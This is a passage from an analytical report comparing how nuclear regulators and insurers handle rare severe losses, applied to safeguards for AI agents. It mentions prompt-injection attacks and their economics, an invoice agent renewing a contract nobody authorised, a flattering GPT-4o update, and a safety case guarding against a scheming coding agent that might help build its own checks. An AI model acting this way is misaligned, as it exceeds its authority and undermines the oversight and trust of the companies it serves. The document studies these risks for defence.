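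Human approval can also come too late. OpenAI's enterprise guide gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Approval before sending limits what the agent can send, but by then the agent has already read the data, which might get out through another permitted route. The company deploying the agent therefore has to limit both what the agent can open and what it can send.

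### What an attack costs

Real attackers are less capable than the one in the two-building game, who knows the odds, loses nothing by attacking and never makes a mistake. Many security games now include attackers who choose imperfectly. In one model that Sinha and colleagues describe, attackers are more likely to choose attractive targets and less likely to choose well-guarded ones, but don't always find the best. *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) goes further by modelling attackers who learn from past successes and failures and have seen only part of what they could attack.

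In April 2026 Google reported on a search for known patterns of prompt injection in a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number of pages made unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a rate that would roughly triple it in a year. The archive leaves out most social media, and it doesn't include email attacks, which are more relevant to a customer-service agent.

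Google expects more and better attacks because agents are becoming more valuable targets while automation makes attacks cheaper. In an invented example, a thief who wants data worth $20,000 and pays $50 per attempt breaks even at a success rate of 0.25%. The thief gains an average of $50 per attempt at a rate of 0.5% but loses $10 at 0.2%, so cutting the rate by 60%, from 0.5% to 0.2%, would stop this thief altogether. If automation reduced the cost to $20 per attempt, however, attacks would be profitable again at 0.2%.

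The invented company's leak filter halves the chance of a leak, which saves $20,000 a year if the number of attempts stays the same. If thieves try twice as often, the filter saves almost nothing. If they give up, it could save nearly all of the $40,000, though that is only half of what the refund check saves.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an approach that depends on making attacks harder to carry out. OpenAI trained an AI model to attack the company's browser agent. When this model finds a new kind of weakness, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and strengthens the safeguards around the agent, ideally before any outsider discovers the same weakness. OpenAI accepts that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but argues that responding quickly can materially reduce real-world risk.

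That is plausible, and OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's hidden reasoning. But OpenAI gives no figure for how far the risk has fallen. It also tells users to limit which accounts the agent can use and to check the agent's requests for confirmation, so it doesn't expect fast response alone to be enough. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says the problem needs continuous work.

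### Nightmare scenarios

Reducing what an attacker could do is a good idea when it has few drawbacks, but a company can always imagine a worse attacker. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, an essay mainly about terrorism, complained that people imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. They count the possible disaster but not the drawbacks of avoiding it, and they expect anyone who wants to go ahead to prove that the disaster is impossible. This method also gives imagination more weight than knowledge, and it can justify opposite decisions, because a nuclear power plant might melt down but a country that doesn't build one might run out of power.

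An attacker might likewise ruin the invented company through its agent, but if the company did without an agent, a competitor with a cheaper service might ruin it. The worst case is ruin either way, so the worst-case rule gives no guidance, as with Harsanyi's two job offers.

These objections are much weaker against removing the permission, because that takes away a specific action the agent can already take and the company loses almost no useful work. Schneier wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* that no agentic system was secure against prompt injection and that people should think hard before deploying one. A company can take a demonstrated attack seriously without treating every imaginable attack as certain. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), which presents 11 case studies of real attacks on agents, recommends starting with an "informed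 and realistic attacker model" before building the system.

Past frequencies also help in deciding how much to spend in total. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* quotes an analysis which found that Americans were nearly a thousand times more likely to die in an accident than to be killed by a terrorist, and concluded that terrorism outside war zones didn't justify substantially higher spending. Guarding one building may send terrorists to another, but it doesn't give them more people or money. The total threat can still grow if attackers multiply or their costs fall, as Google expects for prompt injection.

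### Mistakes don't look for the weak spot

Much of the harm from agents involves no attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes attacks on agents from accidental harm by agents. OpenAI's enterprise guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract.

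An agent like this doesn't study the company's defences, so blocking contract renewals won't lead it to delete files instead. Its past rate of mistakes is a reasonable guide to next year's as long as the agent and its work stay similar. The two-building game therefore gives the company no reason to distrust its figure of 200 wrong refunds a year, or to stop using expected harm to decide how much a refund check is worth.

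But an ordinary mistake can become a target once people learn about it. If customers discover a type of request that reliably gets an undeserved refund, they may share it. At $500 each, 5,000 such refunds would cost $2.5m, more than the data leak. The earlier error rate wouldn't predict this, because it came from customers who didn't know about the flaw. A daily cap on total refunds would limit the loss even if the company hadn't foreseen this.

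## What did nuclear safety learn from each rule?

The first reactor designers had to choose safeguards with no record of reactor accidents. They designed against the worst accident they found believable, and only later tried to estimate how often accidents of each size would happen.

### The maximum credible accident

In the late 1940s, safety advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted nobody to live within 0.01 × √P miles of a reactor, where P is its power in kilowatts. They didn't use probabilities. For a 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, the isolated site where the government made plutonium, the distance was 5 miles. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that the rule soon became unworkable because the zones reached past the boundary of even this site.

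During the 1950s, companies that wanted to build a reactor described its "maximum credible accident" and calculated the radiation dose that people nearby would receive. The companies made widely different assumptions about how much radioactive material would escape and what dose was acceptable, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later noted. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was the regulator until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced it in 1975, then proposed standard criteria. One commenter told it that a safety decision "should not be predicated solely on the worst accident".

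Designers still had to consider likelihood under the worst-case rule because it covered only "credible" accidents. They had to plan for a loss of outside electricity but not for a meteor strike, although a meteor could do far more damage. Someone had judged, without writing down a probability, that meteor strikes were too unlikely to matter.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) struggled to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. In 1957 its researchers estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7bn in property damage. Experts put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the AEC's second attempt, in 1965. Reactors had grown, so the worst case had risen to perhaps 45,000 deaths.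 Under one estimate, a major accident could happen as often as every 500 reactor-years, or twice a year among 1,000 reactors. Another put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC didn't publish the 1965 results.

Until 1966 the US Atomic Energy Commission could still argue that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant, because a containment building would hold whatever escaped. Then its advisers realised that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might breach the building, so containment no longer bounded the worst case as it had for small reactors. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the case for safety then had to rest on a severe accident being improbable rather than impossible.

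Manufacturers could also use "credible" to dismiss a hazard. All four US manufacturers said it wasn't credible that a reactor would fail to shut down during a disturbance. General Electric put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000, at least 40 billion times higher.

### Farmer's curve

In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer, who thought the choice of which accidents to design against was arbitrary, proposed considering the whole range of possible accidents. He drew a limit line on a graph of accident frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine released. The larger the release, the rarer it had to be. If the line simply required an accident ten times as large to be ten times as rare, every point on it would have the same expected harm. Farmer believed the public minded one large accident more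 than many small ones, so his line required large accidents to be rarer still.

Bending the line can change which hazard a company has to deal with first. Suppose the invented company accepts a $2m loss once in 40 years. The straight line below keeps frequency times severity constant. On the steeper line, frequency has to fall about 32-fold for every tenfold rise in severity. (The steepness is made up, and Farmer's own line had a different shape.)

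| Harm | Estimated frequency | Straight limit | Steeper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund, $500 | 200 a year | 100 a year | About 6,300 a year |
| Data leak, $2m | Once in 50 years | Once in 40 years | Once in 40 years |
| Data deletion, $50m | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |

The straight limit requires the company to reduce refunds, while the steeper one requires it to deal with the deletion. The steeper limit still takes the likelihood of each harm into account, so a deletion with a one-in-a-billion chance would pass under both limits.

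Such a curve limits each kind of accident separately, so a plant with ten kinds just under the line has ten times the risk of a plant with one. AEC staff later addressed this with an informal goal of one in a million for all major accidents together and one in ten million for any single scenario. Wellock points out that nobody could verify such goals without generations of operating experience. Beninson and Lindell write in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* that people sometimes misread these curves as showing how likely accidents are, when they only mark which risks are unacceptable.

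### Fault trees and event trees

Analysts had to estimate the frequencies of accidents that had never happened, so they used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safety system to the parts that could have caused it, such as valves, pumps and power supplies. Engineers may already know how often those parts fail.

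Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years, and the core melts if both cooling pumps then fail. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, both fail one time in 10,000 and the core melts once in a million years. Now suppose that one time in 1,000 both pumps fail because a maintenance crew has set them up wrongly, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In total, both pumps now fail about 11 times in 10,000, and the core melts once in about 91,000 years. A third identical pump would barely help, because the crew would probably make the same mistake with it.

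The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full analysis of this kind. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led nearly 60 experts, who studied two reactors. AEC officials had expected a chance of about one in a million, but the team's 1974 draft put it at one in 17,000. The team also estimated that most accidents would do less harm than people had feared. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures, and less from the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on.

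Seven reviewers then spent a year on the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended wider use. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The team had little data on some failures, handled failures with a common cause badly and made statistical mistakes. On the other hand, it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Lewis and colleagues also warned that nobody can list every possible sequence of failures, so the results are always open to doubt.

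Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the average was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared these uncertain figures with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. But an analyst can identify the most important causes of accidents even if the estimate of total risk is wrong. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to small breaks and human error, even though Rasmussen's team had shown that they were important.

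### Three Mile Island

Two months after the NRC's withdrawal, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps didn't deliver water either. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor, as it should have, but then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

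The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) partly blamed a question that had seemed natural to regulators and the industry: "What is the worst kind of equipment failure that can occur?" They had prepared thoroughly for a huge pipe to break and assumed that if they could control that, they needn't worry much about lesser faults. But a large break happens so fast that automatic equipment has to respond, while a small one can leave people hours to make mistakes. An engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned 13 months earlier that operators elsewhere had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling, but nobody passed on new instructions.

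This is strong evidence against preparing only for the largest initial fault. It is weaker evidence against the worst-case rule as defined for agents, because that rule ranks outcomes. A core could melt if a valve stuck and operators then turned off the cooling, so that sequence belonged on any list of severe outcomes. The industry had judged potential harm by the size of the first failure.

Expected-harm analysis did better, though not perfectly. Rasmussen's team had identified small breaks as a major risk, but Bartel notes the team hadn't predicted that operators would misread a meter and turn off pumps they needed. Pigford, a member of the President's Commission, objected in his *Supplemental View* that engineers had already analysed and predicted this type of accident, so it gave no grounds for new fears about reactors. His objection is a better defence of the analysts than of the people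 who failed to act on their analysis.

A company could make the same mistake with a backup. If its dashboard shows that the agent has requested one, managers may assume the backup exists. The error does no harm until somebody deletes the original data.

### Fukushima

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011. According to Bartel, staff at the Fukushima Daiichi plant followed emergency procedures and at first had backup power to cool the reactors. Then a tsunami larger than the plant was designed to withstand knocked out that power and other vital systems, and three cores melted.

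A design limit does not indicate how badly a plant will fail beyond it. Engineers who protect a plant against waves up to a chosen height in effect treat higher waves as not credible. A higher wave can flood every generator in its path at once. Suppose a plant has three backup generators that each fail one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a flood that disables all of them comes once in 1,000 years, the plant will lose its backup power about that often, however reliable the generators are.

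Estimating how often the flood comes instead of choosing a limit doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a clean record is as weak a guide for floods as it is for agents. A flood that comes once in 100 years on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in a century of records. Placing some generators well above the others would help however often the flood comes.

Lewis and colleagues had already doubted the claim in WASH-1400 that earthquakes added almost nothing to the total risk. In 1990, the NRC analysed accidents involving earthquakes and flooding. Analysts had therefore considered such events before Fukushima, and the accident shows how much can depend on the frequency they assign to them.

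### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster. In the late 1960s, General Electric wanted to make emergency cooling so reliable that containment buildings wouldn't need to withstand a meltdown. It also argued that regulators were overlooking small faults that could become serious. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, replied that the company had missed the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". The AEC kept the containment requirement but softened it.

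Three Mile Island showed that General Electric was right about small faults and that Beck was right about containment. More backup pumps wouldn't have helped much once the operators had decided to reduce the cooling. The protection from the containment building didn't depend on that decision, and people outside the plant received no significant dose of radiation.

US regulators now combine both approaches. A plant must withstand a fixed list of design accidents and have several layers of protection (defence in depth), whatever their calculated benefit. Probabilistic assessment then helps regulators find weak points and decide where more effort is needed. In 1995 the NRC called for its wider use, in a way that "complements" the fixed requirements and supports defence in depth. An owner who wants to change a plant's licence on the basis of such an assessment must also show that enough protection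 remains if the assessment is wrong.

The NRC's safety goals, adopted in 1986, provide targets to compare with the assessment's results. A reactor should increase nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident by no more than 0.1%, and there is a similar goal for cancer. NRC staff have also used a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one a century among 100 reactors. These goals guide the regulator and do not prove that any plant meets them.

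The invented company could work in the same order. It would remove the agent's permission to delete backups, keep a second copy that the agent can't reach, and only then rank the remaining safeguards by expected harm. The second copy looks almost worthless if the permission is gone, but if there is a 10% chance that another access token still carries it, as one did at PocketOS, the copy saves up to $5,000 a year in expectation. Under defence in depth, the company would keep the copy even if nobody could justify the 10% estimate.

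### Probabilistic assessment for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to bring these methods to general-purpose AI. An assessor starts from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings let it do, then traces how each could lead to harm. The assessor sorts the likelihood and severity of each path into broad bands, such as powers of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

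The bands are a sensible response to poor data, and writing down the assumptions lets critics check them, which Lewis and colleagues had found difficult with WASH-1400. But the bands are too broad to settle the invented company's choice between adding the refund check and removing the permission, because a factor of two can reverse that choice. The report card also can't include paths that nobody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving ample room for these, though how much is a matter of judgement.

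### A safety case for a coding agent

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted one for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the software for its robots, which work beside people.

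They define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10m, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products. The chance that three months of using the agent causes such harm must stay below 1 in 10,000. They then divide this limit among the causes:

| Cause of unacceptable harm | Limit for three months of use |
|---|---|
| All causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
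| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| – Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| – Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |

Scheming here means the agent covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's. To stop it from sabotaging the robots, RobotCorp would run every code change through several automated tools and have two people review safety-relevant changes without first seeing the agent's explanation. Physical limits on the robots would reduce the harm from any bad code that got through.

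This approach uses severity to decide which harms count and likelihood to decide how much protection they need. Its limit of 1 in 10,000 per quarter is about 0.04% per year. If the invented company adopted the same limits, its 0.1% yearly chance of deletion would be about 2.5 times too high. The refunds and the data leak wouldn't count, because neither reaches $10m. However, the same limit applies to a loss of $11m and a loss of $10bn, whereas Farmer would have required the larger loss to be much rarer.

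The figures are targets, not measurements. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived the 1 in 10,000 limit and that most of the evidence doesn't exist yet. The draft also assigns all of the 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming to harm caused through product code, which leaves nothing for an agent that attacks the company's finance systems. They therefore use the case to decide whether to fund more safety work, not whether to deploy the agent.

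Testing alone could hardly show that the limits hold. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that a three-month deployment has less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm from scheming would require about 120,000 comparable deployments without such harm. Even that many might not be enough, because faulty code can stay in a robot for years before it hurts anyone.

### What changes with the model

Reactor analysts can reuse their data because the physics of a reactor stays the same and a pump of a given design fails in much the same ways from year to year. When the NRC repeated the WASH-1400 exercise in 1990 with more than 15 years of new data, it got similar results, though plants looked somewhat safer. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this kind of analysis is harder for AI because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, a new release or further training can change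 its behaviour, and a capable system may fail in ways its designers never considered.

An agent is therefore more like a control-room operator than a pump, and analysts have struggled to assess operators too. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that nuclear risk assessments assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than plants had experienced. Agents add a difficulty that operators don't, because a new version can replace all of them overnight.

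Barrett and colleagues deal with this by tying their case to one model version, its surrounding software and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't add it to the product until RobotCorp has repeated the checks. This prevents the company from relying on old evidence, but frequent updates could use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

The parts outside the model are easier to assess. Suppose the invented company assumes that its agent will try to delete the backups once a year, and that the access control wrongly allows one attempt in 10,000. The company can then put the yearly chance of deletion at 0.01% without knowing how well the model behaves. A new model changes that figure only if it tries more often or finds a way around the control.

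That exception matters most when the agent can influence its own safeguards. RobotCorp's tools are supposed to catch different faults, but if the agent helped write them, they may all miss the same ones, just as one maintenance crew can disable both pumps. Barrett and colleagues therefore don't count a tool towards the required variety if the agent helped build it.

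## How do insurers handle losses they cannot price?

Insurers base the price of a policy on its expected harm, which they call the expected loss. They use the most severe losses to decide how much capital to hold, how much to cover and whether to offer the policy at all. Actuaries who calculated premiums at a large insurance company told Hogarth and Kunreuther (*Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, 1992) that they first considered the maximum possible loss and how the new risk would fit with everything else the company insured. They worked out a price, starting from the expected loss, only if the risk was acceptable.

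Suppose the invented company wants to insure its data against deletion. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so an insurer might charge $70,000 to cover its costs and make a profit. It would pay no claim in 999 years out of 1,000, but in the remaining year it would owe more than 700 times the annual premium.

The company probably wouldn't insure its wrong refunds. They cost about $100,000 every year, so an insurer would have to charge about that much plus its own costs. Insurers usually leave small, frequent losses with the customer through a deductible, the amount a customer pays before the policy pays anything.

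### Measuring a severe loss

Property insurers use two terms for a severe loss, though their definitions vary. The probable maximum loss is usually the largest loss to expect from one event if the main safeguards work, such as the loss from a warehouse fire when the sprinklers come on. The maximum foreseeable loss is the largest loss to expect if those safeguards fail and only something passive, such as a fire wall, stops the fire.

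If an access control keeps the invented company's agent away from the backups, the probable maximum loss is the $2m leak, but the maximum foreseeable loss is still $50m. A company that ranks safeguards by probable maximum loss therefore gives the control full credit, while one that uses maximum foreseeable loss gives it none.

Neither term requires a probability, but two other measures do. Value at risk is the loss exceeded only in a given share of cases. For example, a one-year value at risk of $10m at 99.5% means that losses exceed $10m in at most one year in 200. Hurricane modelers often call this figure a probable maximum loss too. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst given share of cases, which in this example is the worst 0.5% of years.

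The table shows both measures for a $50m loss at three different likelihoods.

| Yearly chance of a $50m loss | Expected loss | Value at risk, 99.5% | Expected shortfall, 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $0 | $10m |
| 0.4% | $200,000 | $0 | $40m |
| 0.6% | $300,000 | $50m | $50m |

At 0.4%, there is no loss in 99.6% of years, so the value at risk is zero. The worst 0.5% of years consists of 0.4% with a $50m loss and 0.1% with no loss, so the expected shortfall is

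(0.4 × $50m + 0.1 × $0) / 0.5 = $40m

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of expected shortfall*, warn that definitions of expected shortfall can disagree when losses jump, as they do here, from nothing to the full amount. Averaging every year with a loss at least as large as the value at risk would include all years and give $200,000, while averaging only the years with a larger loss would give $50m.

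EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, an article of the EU's Solvency II rules, sets an insurer's required capital at the 99.5% value at risk of its own funds over one year. Losses should therefore use up that capital no more than about once in 200 years. The zero in the table shows that a severe loss can still not count toward value at risk if it is rare enough. It doesn't mean that an insurer could cover the deletion with no capital, because the rule applies to the insurer's whole business.

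Value at risk can also rise when insurers merge, even though merging adds no risk. Suppose two insurers each hold one policy with an independent 0.4% chance of a $50m loss. The value at risk of each policy is zero, so neither insurer would seem to need capital. If they merged, the chance of at least one loss would be about 0.8%, so their combined value at risk would be $50m and they would need that much capital.

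Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, therefore required that the risk of a combined portfolio never exceed the sum of its parts' risks, one of four properties a risk measure should have, in their view. Value at risk fails this requirement, while expected shortfall meets it if defined carefully. The two policies have an expected shortfall of $40m each and about $50.2m together, which is less than the $80m sum.

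Artzner and colleagues also showed that every measure with their four properties equals the largest expected loss over some set of probabilities, which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for ambiguity. For expected shortfall at 99.5%, the set contains every probability up to 200 times the original estimate. Multiplying 0.4% by 200 gives 80%, and 80% of $50m is the same $40m. An insurer that uses expected shortfall therefore acts as if its estimate might be far too low, but the factor of 200 comes from the choice of 99.5%, not from evidence about how wrong the estimate is.

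### What ambiguity does to the price

Hogarth and Kunreuther tested whether actuaries charge more when experts disagree about a probability. They posted questionnaires to 1,165 North American actuaries and got usable answers from about 40%. Each actuary advised an imaginary computer manufacturer on the price of a one-year warranty that would pay $100 if a component failed. In some versions experts agreed on the chance of failure, and in others they disagreed, but the actuary's best estimate was the same in both. Failures were either independent or caused by a flaw that would affect every computer or none.

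With a 1% chance of failure, the expected loss was $1 per computer. The median prices below are for 100,000 computers and come from figures in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993).

| | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $1.05 | $2.00 |
| Every computer fails or none does | $1.22 | $11.11 |

This is one of the more extreme comparisons, and only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, but the pattern held across the study. When all the computers would fail together, the expected loss averaged 60% of the price if experts agreed and 36% if they disagreed. Six actuaries refused to insure, and five of them had been given the version in which experts disagreed and the computers shared a flaw. Another actuary, who explained each step while pricing a similar case, said they would either refuse or charge "near 100 cents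 to the dollar".

When either every computer fails or none does, the insurer faces a single gamble. Under expected-utility theory, disagreement about the probability of failure shouldn't affect the price, because the best estimate is the same with or without it. The actuaries behaved more like Ellsberg's bettors, who preferred known odds to unknown ones.

Some of the extra charge makes sense even for an insurer that cares only about expected profit. If several insurers estimate an uncertain probability, the one with the lowest estimate will probably offer the lowest price and win the customer. The winner has therefore likely guessed too low, so every insurer has a reason to add a margin.

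Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and what to charge. They wrote to 190 insurance companies and received 171 completed questionnaires from 43 of them. One question was about an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $1m, an expected loss of $10,000. The average answers implied these premiums:

- **Known chance, known cost:** $17,500
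- **Known chance, uncertain cost:** $24,400
- **Disputed chance, known cost:** $27,000
- **Both uncertain:** $32,300

The underwriters were asked to leave out expenses and profit, so even $17,500 includes a large margin for risk. All these prices are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may quote more carefully when they could lose a real customer.

A similar markup would change the invented company's ranking of safeguards. When both figures were uncertain, the underwriters priced cover for the tank at 3.23 times its expected loss. At that multiple, cover for the deletion would cost about $160,000 a year. If the company had to buy this cover, and its insurer gave full credit for removing the permission, the company would save twice as much by removing the permission as by buying the refund check.

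Insurers' willingness to offer cover also depends on the type of ambiguity. Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed reinsurers, who insure other insurers, after only 9% had answered a questionnaire. The reinsurers said they would probably still offer cover if experts disagreed about the odds, but at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact or couldn't tell how good their information was. An insurer can therefore charge for the disagreement between the invented company's two engineers, but might refuse to cover a company that doesn't know what its agent's access tokens allow.

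The theoretical paper *Ambiguity and insurance* combines these motives by modelling an insurer that maximises profit while keeping its chance of ruin within a limit. When estimates of that chance vary widely, the insurer may need to hold more capital and charge higher premiums. Each customer's premium then depends on what else the insurer covers.

### One model, many customers

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 0.4% chance a year of a $50m loss. It expects four losses a year, costing $200m, and in at least 99.5% of years it has no more than ten, costing $500m, or $500,000 per policy. If premiums provide the expected $200,000 per policy, the insurer needs another $300,000 of capital per policy to cover ten losses.

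Now suppose all 1,000 companies run agents on the same model, and losses happen only when a fault in that model affects all of them. The expected loss is still $200m a year, but one year in 250 the insurer owes $50bn. That is $50m per policy, however many policies the insurer sells. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting their money at risk, the capital for each policy costs about $2.5m a year, compared with $15,000 when the losses were independent.

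Insurers call this accumulation. Value at risk at 99.5% misses it completely in this example, because a fault that happens once in 250 years falls outside the limit. The expected shortfall is $40bn, and it is still more than $10bn if a quarter of each company's risk comes from the shared fault. If every loss were independent, it would be about $540m.

Insurers' customers often share models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents, but the report also has contributors from large insurers, universities and AI developers. One of its examples is a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. The update could affect many businesses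 at once until OpenAI reversed it about a week later.

Trout and colleagues mention two things that reduce this risk. The big developers each offer several models that fail in different ways, and many companies keep a second developer's model ready as a backup. A backup helps a lot if the first model stops working, but much less if it keeps running and makes the wrong payments.

The same thing can happen inside one company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line that lets through a whole run of defective products before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims. Many policies limit the payout for each event, so the amount the insurer pays can depend on whether these claims count as one loss or thousands. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers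 counted as one event or two.

### Exclusions and agent policies in late 2026

Most insurance policies were written before anyone was thinking about AI agents and neither include nor exclude them. Trout and colleagues say that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from such policies in March 2026. Insurers have started to remove this exposure. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. As Lyons explains, one of them (CG 40 47) removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any trained system that can create content such as text or code. An agent built on a language model would fit that definition.

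Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. No state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a product to replace the excluded cover.

Some insurers have drafted their own exclusions. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 threats from AI with 26 policies and exclusions. They list filings by W. R. Berkley, AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia, relying on press reports for some. An insurer that files an exclusion can use it but may not add it to every policy. By the paper's count, one W. R. Berkley exclusion, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, excludes 39 of the 55 threats. The standard Verisk wording clearly excludes only three, but the researchers expect it to exclude more in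 practice.

The general liability exclusions probably make little difference to the invented company, because that kind of policy mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property. It was unlikely to pay for wrong refunds or the company's own deleted data anyway. Policies for cyberattacks and professional mistakes are more relevant, but Leung and colleagues found that most standard cyber policies have no terms specifying whether AI is covered. If a policy requires unauthorised access, for example, an insurer could argue that it doesn't cover data deleted by an agent with a valid permission.

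A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. AIUC advertises up to $50m for harm from agents, and Armilla, which works with Lloyd's insurers, raised its limit to $25m in January 2026. Trout and colleagues call the current policies expensive and often narrow, and say the largest companies will need limits 10 to 100 times as high. Leung and colleagues studied what insurers advertise, and note that the contracts may cover less.

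AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. To get certified, a company must put specific safeguards in place, such as filters that check an agent's answers against its sources, and the agent must reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. For underwriters in general, Trout and colleagues recommend asking:

- whether the agent carries out actions or only suggests them, and how closely people supervise it
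- what it can access, and whether its owner limits how fast it can act
- whether the company can roll back changes and switch to a fallback
- whether the people responsible can explain the main safeguards, including Meta's Rule of Two

Some of these questions are about likelihood, but the ones on access, speed limits and rollback are mostly about how large a loss could get. Another company, Harbor, plans to go further by monitoring its customers' agents, blocking bad actions before they happen and covering the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

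Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results to make up for the lack of loss records. They point out that nuclear insurers were rating accidents "with remarkable accuracy" by the 1970s despite having little data, partly because they employed engineers and inspected plants. This precedent is encouraging, but agents change much faster than reactors.

Nobody has solved accumulation, the risk that one model's failure hits many of an insurer's customers. Leung and colleagues found no product that protects insurers against it. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers for now keep their limits low and exclude some failures of the underlying model. These exclusions may leave a customer without cover for the event it fears most. They are also hard to apply, because without detailed logs it can be impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused a loss.

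### Who pays above the limit?

An insurer can reduce its worst-case loss by lowering the policy limit. If an AI agent causes $500m of harm and the limit is $50m, the insurer pays $50m. The insured company pays as much of the remaining $450m as it can. If it goes bankrupt, the victims bear the rest unless the government helps them.

A $50m policy limit also affects which safeguards an insurer will reward. A safeguard that cuts a possible loss from $500m to $60m prevents $440m of harm but saves the insurer nothing, since it would pay $50m either way. Halving the chance of the loss would halve the insurer's expected payment. Premium discounts can therefore favour safeguards that make disasters less likely over ones that make them smaller, even where reducing their size would benefit the public more.

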